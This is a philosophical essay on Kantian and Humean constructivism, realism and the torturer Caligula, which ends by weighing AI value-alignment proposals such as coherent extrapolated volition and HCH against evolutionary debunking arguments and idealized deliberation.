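A worse problem is that the torturer's community might agree with him. Imagine an island where people grow up enjoying the torture of shipwrecked sailors, and only one girl pities the victims. The practice is stable and the islanders' values are coherent. Checking the girl's feelings against everyone else's would count against her pity. Maclure says that people like us could hardly abandon the principle of equal dignity unless someone forced us to. That may well be true, but the islanders never had that principle. An expressivist can still condemn them, because she speaks from her own values. But she can't say that listening to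 each other more carefully would have shown them they were wrong.

### Making sense of oneself

J. David Velleman thinks something in action itself favours morality, though it doesn't guarantee it. He starts with a person who is sobbing uncontrollably. After a while she realises what she is crying about, sees that crying makes sense, and settles down to have a good cry. He argues in *Responses to Critics* (2014) that her crying has become an action because her understanding of it now guides it. If she had been unable to think of any reason to cry, her tears would have tapered off.

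Velleman concludes that whenever people act, they aim to make sense to themselves, in addition to whatever else they want. This aim gives actions a standard of success, much as truth does for beliefs. It is easier to achieve with other people. He compares people to improvising actors, who each have to act in character, though what is in character depends on what the others are doing. A society therefore develops a way of life, just as a troupe develops familiar scenes that everyone can play.

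According to Hazlett's (2009) review of Velleman's *How We Get Along*, morality comes in because honest cooperation makes it easier for people to understand themselves. Practical reason therefore favours ways of life that are transparent and mutual, with rules that apply to everyone. A man with two secret families, for instance, has to remember which story he has told to whom, and may end up unsure who he is. The publisher's description of the book calls the result "Kinda Kantian", because practical reasoning is pro-moral but doesn't require anyone to act morally.

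Hazlett questions whether everyone who acts has this aim. He says that he eats a bagel because he is hungry, not because it would make sense for him to eat one. Velleman answers that the aim mostly works unconsciously. He cites experiments in which people come to believe things that an experimenter has induced them to assert, as if to bring their attitudes into line with their behaviour.

The philosopher Phil Clark grants that a cook making shrimp Alfredo may want what he does with the shrimp to make sense, but doubts that he needs any general aim of making sense. Without one, different actions would have different standards. Velleman replies that before the cook has decided what to make, he has to compare his options by how much sense each would make, and an aim that concerned only shrimp couldn't help him do that.

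Even if Velleman is right about this, Caligula's behavior is easy to understand. He hurts people because he wants them to suffer. Letting a prisoner go would be much more puzzling. Hazlett mentions a committed racist who could not make sense of herself if she shared a drinking fountain with people she despises. Her need to make sense of herself counts against improving. The same need could even make a moderately cruel person worse, if she found it confusing to be kind on some days and cruel on others.

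Velleman doesn't claim that reason will make everyone moral, so these people do not refute him. On his view, Caligula may have something to gain from a more open and cooperative life. But if Caligula already understands himself perfectly well, he has little to gain and makes no mistake by refusing it.

### Street on loss and on who one is

Street later suggested that all agents face the problem of losing what they value, and that the best solution involves an ethical point of view. One of her examples, in "Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss" (2016), is Kisa Gotami, a mother in a Buddhist story who goes nearly mad with grief when her child dies. In the traditional telling, she begs the Buddha for medicine, and he asks her to bring him a mustard seed from a house where nobody has died. She goes from door to door but finds no such house. By the end her loss is no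 smaller, but she no longer thinks of it as hers alone, and she feels for the people she has met.

This explains how a problem of one's own could lead to compassion, but it is less clear that the problem must do so. Many people cope with loss through work or drink, or by caring less, and a tyrant might reasonably keep more prisoners than he needs in case some escape. Street has to show that such remedies fail by the standards of the people who use them.

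*Street Explains the Difference Between “Me” and “Not Me”*, in The Bates Student, reports a talk in which Street described a mistake that a torturer might be making. Victoria, a hiker, has broken her leg. Karyn wants to help her, Serena walks away, and Sadie is amused by Victoria's pain and wants to make it worse. A realist thinks that Serena and Sadie are missing a fact about how they should live. Street suggests instead that Sadie fails to see who she is.

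Street borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry. A shopper notices a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor and looks for whoever is making the mess. When he realises that the sugar is coming from his own trolley, he immediately changes his behaviour. Street thinks Sadie could make a similar discovery. In meditation, people can learn to regard their bodies, thoughts and pains as things that appear in awareness, and to identify with the awareness itself. But awareness is present in Victoria too. If Sadie is that awareness, she is in Victoria as much as in Sadie, so the broken leg she is laughing at is her own.

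If this is right, Caligula is not fully informed. Like Laura with her bluefin tuna, he would be missing a fact, in his case that his victims are, in the relevant sense, himself. Street could say this without adding any moral facts to the world.

The suggestion depends on a very controversial claim about what people are. Awareness is present in both women, but that doesn't obviously make them the same subject, just as both being alive doesn't make them the same organism. Sadie doesn't feel the pain in Victoria's leg, and most people will think that this is the difference between them.

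Perry's example also raises a second difficulty. The shopper stops because he already doesn't want to make a mess, and the discovery only redirects that concern. Sadie would presumably stop too, if she cares about her own pain. But a Caligula who aims solely at suffering may not mind whose suffering it is. If he learned that he was also his victims, he might be willing to suffer for that aim. So even this argument works only if he values something in particular, as Humeans claim.

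### The one conclusion for everybody

In her 2016 reply to Dworkin, "Objectivity and Truth", Street makes an exception to her claim that nothing substantive follows from every standpoint. She thinks one conclusion about reasons does, namely constructivism itself. Guardo explains that she relies on her evolutionary argument, which gives realists two options. They can say that natural selection shaped people's values without any connection to independent moral facts. In that case most of those values are probably wrong, and people have hardly any idea what they have reason to do. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the moral facts. But this is a scientific hypothesis, and a better one is that certain values helped our ancestors survive and reproduce whether or not they matched any moral facts.

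Guardo points out that both parts of the argument rely on claims about what people should believe. One is that someone who accepts that her values have no connection to the moral facts should conclude that most of her values are probably wrong. The other is that people should prefer hypotheses that are simple and clear and that explain a lot. Street is also a constructivist about reasons for belief, so on her view these claims hold for a person only if they follow from that person's own standpoint.

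A person's own standards for belief might not require her to accept Street's argument. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually believes what her other beliefs make likely, but not when doing so would make her severely depressed. Believing that most of her values are wrong would depress her that much, so by her own standards she shouldn't draw that conclusion. Shannon is peculiar, but she plainly still has beliefs, just as someone can have beliefs without caring about simplicity in science. So Street's argument doesn't work from every possible standpoint, and Street can't insist that it does while being a constructivist about belief.

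Guardo would give up the claim about every standpoint, and he thinks this would do little damage to Street's case, since the realists she wants to persuade do care about evidence and simplicity. But the claim also helped her with another objection. If constructivism is itself a judgement about reasons, and such judgements are true only relative to a standpoint, a realist might say that constructivism isn't true relative to the realist's own standpoint. Street could answer that it is true relative to everyone's. Without that answer, she can still deny that constructivism is a judgement about practical reasons, an option Guardo mentions in a note. That seems the better reply anyway, because a theory of what reasons are isn't a judgement about what to do.

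None of this changes what constructivism implies about Caligula. If Street were right that Caligula is committed to constructivism, he would be committed to a theory on which he has every reason to go on torturing his prisoners.

### Queues, duels and grammar

Kantians have also tried to rely more on contingent facts. In *Practical Reason Not as Such*, Walden (2018) claims that the dispute between Korsgaard and Street leaves out much of what shapes people's actions. Korsgaard appeals to what all practical reasoning involves and Street to each person's particular values, while Walden is interested in what lies between.

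Walden gives the example of Igor, who arrives at a museum and sees a row of people standing about. Igor sees it as a queue, joins the end, and never seriously considers walking past. He also grew up in a culture of honour, so when someone insults him, he challenges them to a duel. Following the philosopher Sally Haslanger, Walden explains this behaviour by schemas, clusters of concepts and attitudes that people absorb from their culture and that affect which options they notice.

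Walden compares schemas to grammar. English speakers choose what to say, but they can't simply decide that verbs needn't agree with their subjects. A mistake just sounds wrong to them, although speakers together may change the rule over centuries. Yet the rule isn't part of language as such, because other languages do without it. Walden argues that constructivists can derive reasons from contingent features of this kind, which individual agents can't change at will but which agency doesn't require.

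If so, people could break norms that belong to their own way of reasoning even though they neither chose nor value them, as a careless speaker breaks the grammar of her own language. Perhaps Caligula can't think of someone as a guest or a fellow citizen without ruling out some ways of treating that person.

But schemas also call for Igor to fight duels. A woman who grew up deferring to men may still feel that it is rude to interrupt them long after she has decided that it isn't. Walden himself notes that social norms can survive people's conscious resistance. It would be perverse to say that this norm gives her a reason to keep quiet. A constructivist therefore needs a way to tell which schemas have authority, and if the test is what the woman values on reflection, the constructivist has returned to Street's view.

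In another 2018 paper, *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, Walden mentions a different argument, on which agency has social conditions because it is an "interactive kind". Roughly, what it is to be an agent depends partly on how agents understand themselves and each other. Walden thinks that this commits agents to negotiating about what agency is, and that this negotiation is the same as making laws together in what Kant called a realm of ends. Caligula would then be at fault for refusing to negotiate with his prisoners. But he might reply that he negotiates with senators and generals, and that this is enough for him to remain an agent.

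### Agents who need each other

Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, thinks the purpose of Kantian constructivism is to explain why moral reasons have a grip on people. He thinks philosophers have misunderstood it, because they usually treat it as an attempt to get objective morality without mysterious facts. If moral facts existed independently of us, someone could be aware of them and still wonder what they had to do with her. Korsgaard avoids this problem by deriving morality from agency.

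Samuel thinks that her solution may cut people off from each other instead. Suppose you promise yourself that you will smile at strangers more. If you then pass one without smiling, you have broken a promise that concerned him, but you haven't wronged him, because you never owed him the smile. If all obligations come from what I must do to be an agent, then hurting you may likewise be a failure toward myself rather than a wrong to you.

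Samuel therefore draws on Fichte and Hegel, for whom people become agents only through relations of mutual recognition with others. Korsgaard, by contrast, requires only that an agent could enter such relations if other people were present.

This view better describes what is wrong with torture. Caligula wrongs his prisoners as well as failing to live up to his own humanity. It also suggests a mistake he might be making. In Hegel's account of a master and his slave, the master wants recognition but gets it from someone whose opinion he has taught himself to despise. A Caligula who wants his prisoners to acknowledge his greatness is in the same position.

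But people don't need everyone's recognition to become agents. Free people in slave-owning societies have often had elaborate relations of mutual respect. An emperor who grew up in such a society could have become an agent through his family and tutors, and then denied his prisoners any standing. Samuel accepts that determinate moral norms don't follow from agency, even when agency is social. He thinks the most promising option is to say that mutual recognition develops into concrete forms of social life. But those forms differ, and some have accommodated torturers.

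### Authority over everyone

Bagnoli argued in 2019 that Humeans cannot account for the authority that people claim for some ethical judgements. Someone who says that nobody may torture means to include people with unusual values. Bagnoli thinks purely formal versions of Humean constructivism can't make sense of such judgements at all. Humeans who hold more substantive versions recognise that people make these judgements, but don't fully justify them. She considers this a step backwards from Kantian constructivism, which was meant to explain why moral obligations have authority.

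She is right about Dorsey and Driver. That most human beings naturally feel pity, or that most social creatures care about each other, may explain why nearly everyone has a reason not to torture. It doesn't explain why the exceptions have one, and they are the people the judgement against torture most needs to cover. Lenman can reply that an expressivist has no trouble condemning torture by anyone, anywhere. But Bagnoli wants the judgement to have an authority that Caligula would have to acknowledge if he reasoned properly, and expressing disapproval of him doesn't supply it.

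Bagnoli's criticism establishes that universal authority would be worth having and that Humeans lack it, but Kantians still have to show that they can supply it. If the arguments for valuing humanity fail, Kantians lack it too, and people who claim universal authority for their judgements are claiming more than any constructivist can give them.

Humeans who appeal to human nature may get this authority only by becoming realists without admitting it. Driver says that an arbitrary judgement fails to reflect "real value", and Bagnoli notes that this sounds like realism. Dorsey's "sound state" raises a similar suspicion. If a sound state is whatever state lets people see what is really valuable, then value exists prior to anyone's responses, and Dorsey's account has not explained it. If it is only the usual state of human beings, his account is not realist, but it is hard to see why being unusual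 should be a mistake. He needs a description of soundness that avoids both problems. Acquaintance is a good start, since a judge should know what he is judging, but it is too weak to exclude Caligula.

An appeal to human nature is far from realism, even when both condemn the same people. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin suggested that if human beings grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A realist can say that these women would be wrong, but if shared human nature sets the standard and theirs approves of the killing, they would be right. Dorsey could avoid this result by judging them by actual human nature too. The women could then ask why human beings as they happen to be should have authority over everyone else, just as Caligula asked why his neighbours should have authority over him.

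## Could a long and careful human deliberation end in the wrong values?

Gibbard's Caligula is imaginary, but people have seriously proposed letting a long human deliberation settle which values to act on. Two of the best-known proposals come from researchers who asked what a very powerful AI should aim at and didn't trust anyone, including themselves, to write down the right values in advance.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had longer to grow up together. It would act on these predicted wishes only where they largely agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky meant this procedure as a starting point,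 which could be replaced with something better based on people's extrapolated wishes.

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person called Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine, which gives whatever answer Hugh would give if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as his most precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, and admitted that it had plenty of problems.

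Both are specified procedures, so a constructivist is as free as a realist to ask whether they might go wrong.

### Six possible faults

Suppose a country uses one of these procedures, or asks two hundred adults to meet every week for thirty years, to decide what it owes to foreigners. The table lists six possible faults and how each view would judge them. The Kantian accepts Korsgaard's argument for valuing humanity. The Humean who appeals to human nature follows Dorsey in judging people's values by a nature that humans share.

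| Possible fault | Humean | Humean who appeals to human nature | Kantian | Realist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information: they think foreigners spread disease | Mistaken if the truth would change what follows from their other values | Mistaken for the same reason, or because they have never met a foreigner | Mistaken about what respect for foreigners requires | Mistaken about the facts, though they might reach the right values by luck |
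| Persuasion that bypasses reasons: a charming speaker turns them against foreigners | Mistaken while their old values remain, but not once new ones have replaced them | Mistaken if the speaker has distorted their natural responses | Mistaken if they now think foreigners count for nothing | Mistaken if the speaker has led them away from the truth |
| Gradual change: over the years they stop caring about foreigners | Not mistaken if nothing they still value requires them to care | Mistaken if people in a sound state would still care | Mistaken, because valuing anything still commits them to valuing foreigners | Mistaken if foreigners matter, however slow the change |
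| Prejudiced starting attitudes | Mistaken if the prejudice conflicts with their other values or rests on a false belief | Mistaken unless the prejudice is part of human nature | Mistaken if they think foreigners count for nothing | Mistaken if foreigners matter, even if no amount of deliberation would reveal it |
| Unrepresentative participants: no foreigner takes part | The result may be right for those present and give foreigners no reasons | Little harm done if everyone shares the same nature | Mistaken if the result ignores the humanity of those absent | Harmful if it keeps the participants from seeing part of the truth |
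| A coherent but cruel result | Not mistaken | Mistaken if cruelty goes against human nature | Mistaken | Mistaken |

The views hardly differ about false information. All of them imply that Fred chose the wrong box, and Yudkowsky's procedure would correct him. HCH is less reliable here. A thousand copies of Hugh can check one another's arithmetic, but if Hugh never thinks to question a false belief he has about foreigners, his copies may not either.

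Persuasion is harder to judge. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now thinks reading it would brainwash her, but afterward she would think it had shown her the truth. One possible test counts persuasion as brainwashing if it would have worked whatever its message was. But Carlsmith points out that people become attached to their home towns in much this way, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. A dangerous idea might also pass the test, because it might persuade people only through what it says.

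A Humean can advise an altruist not to read a book that could convert her to egoism, because her present values count against becoming an egoist. But if she reads it and the conversion is complete, nothing in her new standpoint shows that she went wrong. A realist can say that she is still wrong, but his only objection to persuasion that happens to lead people to the truth is that it is risky. A Kantian can object both to the egoism and to an author who manipulates readers. If the book had only made her prefer chess to music, though, the Kantian would not object to her new preference.

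The two procedures differ in how far they let values change. Each copy of Hugh starts out as Hugh is today, so the copies' values don't have long to drift. Yudkowsky's procedure allows for more change, because people are supposed to grow up. He therefore suggested giving people's remote future selves more power to prevent things than to promote them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that these selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

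A Humean should like this rule, because the further people's values have moved, the less likely the new ones are to follow from what anyone cares about today. A realist has less reason to like it, because a value that makes no sense to anyone now might be correct, and later people might have discovered that.

### Street's evolutionary argument

Prejudice is the fault that longer deliberation seems least able to cure, because people deliberate with the values they already have. Street's evolutionary argument against realism, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), begins with the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced those values. Nearly everyone thinks that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite attitudes would have left few descendants,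 because they would have run off cliffs and attacked their young.

Evolution influences our value judgements indirectly. Our ancestors probably inherited a tendency to feel that a favour calls for something in return. Such tendencies shape what people later judge, though nobody inherits the judgement that one ought to return favours. If human beings had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they had to kill other men's children, and women might not blame them for it.

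Street then asks realists how these evolutionary pressures are related to the independent truths about value that they believe in. If there is no relation, trusting our values would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck, so most of our values would probably be wrong.

A realist may reply that people can also correct their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that people can only assess some of their values in the light of others, so if selection has distorted most of them, people are using distorted values to judge distorted values. This part of her argument matters most for idealized deliberation. If she is right, a realist who denies any relation between selection and the truth about values should expect thirty years of careful discussion to leave people about as far from that truth as they were at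 the start.

Suppose instead that there is a relation, because ancestors who could recognise truths about value had more descendants. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks that it loses to a rival scientific hypothesis, the adaptive link account. On that hypothesis, values helped our ancestors by connecting situations with useful responses, rather as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Feeling that a favour calls for a return made people cooperate, and cooperation paid. This explains why these particular values spread without mentioning whether they are true. (The same argument does not threaten belief in cliffs. To explain why it was useful to believe that there was a cliff ahead, we have to suppose that people who ignored it fell off.)

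Realists have challenged both halves of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that a realist can escape the dilemma whether a certain normative claim is true or false. For example, the claim might be that agony is bad. If it is true, selection pushed people towards a truth just by making them avoid injuries, without any special ability to detect value. If it is false, people are badly wrong about value anyway, and Street's argument gives realists no new problem. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a philosophy handout from 2011, adds that tracking and coincidence may not be the only options.

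These replies may be enough to protect a realist's confidence that agony is bad. They give less support to the belief that a foreigner's agony matters as much as a neighbour's, because selection probably favoured people who cared more about their own group. A realist who holds that belief needs another reason to think deliberation would lead people to it.

### Why an evolved value can still be correct

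On Street's view, what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, however they came to have them, so she doesn't conclude that people should distrust all their evolved values. Natural selection led people to think that breaking their bones is bad, and on her view it is bad, because that judgement survives scrutiny in light of everything else they value. The match between evolved values and truths about value is no coincidence, since those truths follow from what people value.

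She says the same about prejudice. Suppose a man thinks he has reason to treat outsiders worse. He is mistaken if he would give up this judgement in reflective equilibrium, the state in which he has adjusted his judgements until they fit together. His mistake would then be that the prejudice doesn't fit with his other values, even if he had picked it up from a newspaper.

Knowing where a value came from can still matter to someone who cares about its origin. Carlsmith imagines Betty, who is passionate about a political cause but would reject her feelings if she knew they came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice. Most people would probably be uneasy to learn that they distrust foreigners only because their ancestors competed with strangers for food. But if a man learns this and doesn't care, a Humean can't say that the origin of his distrust makes it a mistake.

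Humeans who appeal to human nature have more trouble with evolved prejudice. If hostility to outsiders is as natural as love of one's children, it may meet their standard. The forum post *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* proposes to replace extrapolated volition with an evolutionary account of human values. Ideally, this account would include a theory of when people get their values wrong, for example in conditions unlike those they evolved for. Such a theory could explain why people crave too much sugar. It is less clear why hostility to outsiders should count as an error under the theory and kindness to distant strangers as correct, since both can now occur in conditions very unlike those of a small tribe.

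A Kantian can avoid relying on any particular evolved attitude. If valuing anything commits people to valuing humanity, it doesn't matter whether evolution made them love or hate their neighbours. But Kantians also use evolved minds to make that argument, so a realist who is told that evolution has distorted his reasoning may fairly ask whether it has distorted theirs too.

### Choosing an AI's values

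Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that anyone choosing values for an AI has to take evolutionary debunking arguments seriously. They compare such an argument to discovering that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. An engineer who learned that her values were like that belief would have less reason to build them into a system that could shape humanity's future.

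Letting people deliberate wouldn't remove the problem. Someone has to decide whose preferences to count, and evolved attitudes may influence that decision. Dale and Saad imagine people excluding the preferences of digital minds because of a bias unrelated to whether those minds matter. Evolution may also have favoured certain ideas about fairness because they helped people cooperate. If so, a procedure may seem fair for reasons unrelated to whether it is fair.

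Dale and Saad doubt that Street's constructivism offers a safe escape, even though it allows evolved values to be correct. Suppose that correct values are those people would keep after fully informed reflection, and that someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong would give up this belief because of certain facts about its evolution. Then evidence for those facts is evidence against the belief, even for a constructivist. Their argument is right, but the threat is much milder than the one realists face, since the facts about evolution count against the belief only because of how the person would respond to them.

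Dale and Saad also point out that constructivism is itself a claim about how things are independently of anyone's attitudes, so an evolutionary argument might undermine it too. Street had replied to a similar objection in a note to her 2006 paper. She imagines an alien with completely different values who reaches her view of what value is for the same reasons she does. The alien couldn't have relied on human values to get there. She acknowledges that her reply assumes the alien shares human standards for belief.

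A procedure like HCH might have trouble sorting good evolutionary arguments from bad ones. Christiano has also proposed a training method in which copies of an AI system each work on part of a problem. Dale and Saad expect this method to struggle with evolutionary arguments, because such arguments involve ethics, the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of science at once, and nobody knows how to divide them into parts that copies could solve separately. Hugh would face the same difficulty if he tried to divide them among his own copies.

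Dale and Saad think an AI should err towards changing its values too little in response to such arguments. A powerful and otherwise safe AI that changed its values wrongly could cause a catastrophe, whereas changing them rightly wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. So they suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed.

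### When good idealizations disagree

Carlsmith questions the view that what is valuable for someone depends on what an idealized version of them would value. He had been inclined to accept this view, but he doubts that there is a single right way to idealize a person. Even a seemingly neutral requirement like full information doesn't determine how much weight to give simple principles when they conflict with strong intuitions, or explain why people should trust what they think when calm over what they think when passionate.

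People's current preferences may not settle which kind of idealization to use, because many people are torn about that and those who aren't may be making a mistake. Someone might be happy to let a cult leader guide his reflection, for example. Replying that he wouldn't choose this if he were better informed and more reflective uses one idealization to choose another. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. Requiring that the idealized person approve of how they got there doesn't help, because a successfully brainwashed person might approve of the brainwashing.

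Any stopping point can also seem arbitrary. If ten copies of Carlsmith think for a thousand years, and ten more check each step, why not use a hundred copies? HCH has no limit on copies, but someone still has to choose Hugh and decide how long each copy may think and what it may read.

Suppose that Maya goes through two idealizations. In one she reads the Stoics before she nurses her dying father, and in the other she nurses him first. By the end of both, she has read the same books and knows the same facts, and nobody can find an error in either idealization. But in the first she values peace of mind above everything else, and in the second she would rather love people deeply and grieve for them.

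If Maya's present values don't favour one result over the other, a Humean should say there is no right answer yet about which life is better for her. The Kantian will probably say both lives are permissible, as long as neither version of Maya stops respecting other people. A realist can say that one version has missed something, though he may not know which.

Carlsmith thinks people can tolerate much of this. Hardly any plausible idealization of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats, so doing either would still be a mistake for him. Where his idealized selves disagree, he thinks he has to choose which, if any, to listen to, and that this choice partly creates his values instead of discovering them. He would say the same even if they all agreed. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject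 that self.

Street has a different reply to the friend, because for her an imagined future self is only a guide to what follows from his present values. If the friend's horror of cruelty is among his firmest values, cruelty probably doesn't follow from his standpoint, whatever some process would turn him into. So she doesn't have to choose one idealization. But where his values conflict and he has no settled way of weighing them, she faces the same gap as Carlsmith.

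Whether careful reflection would bring nearly everyone to the same values is an empirical question, and agreement would mean different things to different philosophers. For a Humean, it would show that the same values follow from many standpoints, provided that the reflection was sound. For a realist, it would be evidence of the truth only if something other than a shared evolutionary history explained it. If human beings all started with the same prejudice, a thousand people deliberating separately might agree because none of them could detect it. Carlsmith worries about an idea so infectious that it would take over every version of him on the way to full information, and in that case their perfect agreement would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

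### Whose standpoint does a group have?

Street's test is about what follows from one agent's standpoint. An agreement among two hundred people needn't follow from any one of their standpoints. If half want to welcome refugees and half want to close the border, they might settle on a quota that nobody thinks is right. A Humean can say that each of them has reason to accept the quota, if each values peace with the others more than winning. But that reason comes from each person's own values, so someone who doesn't care about peace may not have it.

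HCH avoids this difficulty by consulting only Hugh. If he is prejudiced against foreigners, the copies of himself that he consults are too. HCH's answers may show what follows from his standpoint, but that gives other people no reason to live by them unless they serve something those people care about.

Yudkowsky includes everyone's extrapolated preferences and looks for overlap. He considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests what to do where people fail to agree. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips if nearly everyone would want to avoid that, but it should not interfere with their pizzas if they would still disagree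 about toppings.

Yudkowsky considered what would happen under his proposal if only 20% of people turned out to care about being nice, however far the AI extrapolated their wishes. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from later decisions. Yudkowsky accepted that his proposal allowed this. When a correspondent felt uneasy about it but couldn't say why, Yudkowsky suggested that the unease came from a belief that some rights hold whatever anyone thinks of them. He added that an AI could learn about such rights only from people, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he expected to get at least three wrong.

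If the 80% are coherent and fully informed, a Humean has to say they make no mistake by their own standards. On this view, the 20% have every reason to stop them, but there is no standpoint of humanity as a whole from which the vote is wrong. A realist can say the vote is wrong because the victims' suffering matters. A Kantian can say the voters have overlooked what valuing anything commits them to, at least if the victims are rational or Korsgaard's extension of her argument to animals succeeds.

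Neither has a procedure that would have prevented the vote. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off. But the judge might reject an improvement. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

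The rules for combining people's wishes can also give a small group enormous power. In a 2023 note on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this problem in an idea of Nick Bostrom's, in which people's representatives negotiate and a lottery makes one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad for the others as heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 if the talks fail, which is slightly worse than nothing. So the 1% can demand almost the entire future in return for not creating hell.

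A Humean can explain why the 99% have excellent reasons to reject this rule and the 1% to insist on it, but she can't call either rule the correct way to combine their standpoints unless something in all of those standpoints favours it. Changing the rule later may be difficult. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano suggests idealizing people in small steps, each of which they approve before taking the next, but he warns that for a group even the early steps can change who holds power. Those who gain from the first step will have more say over the second.
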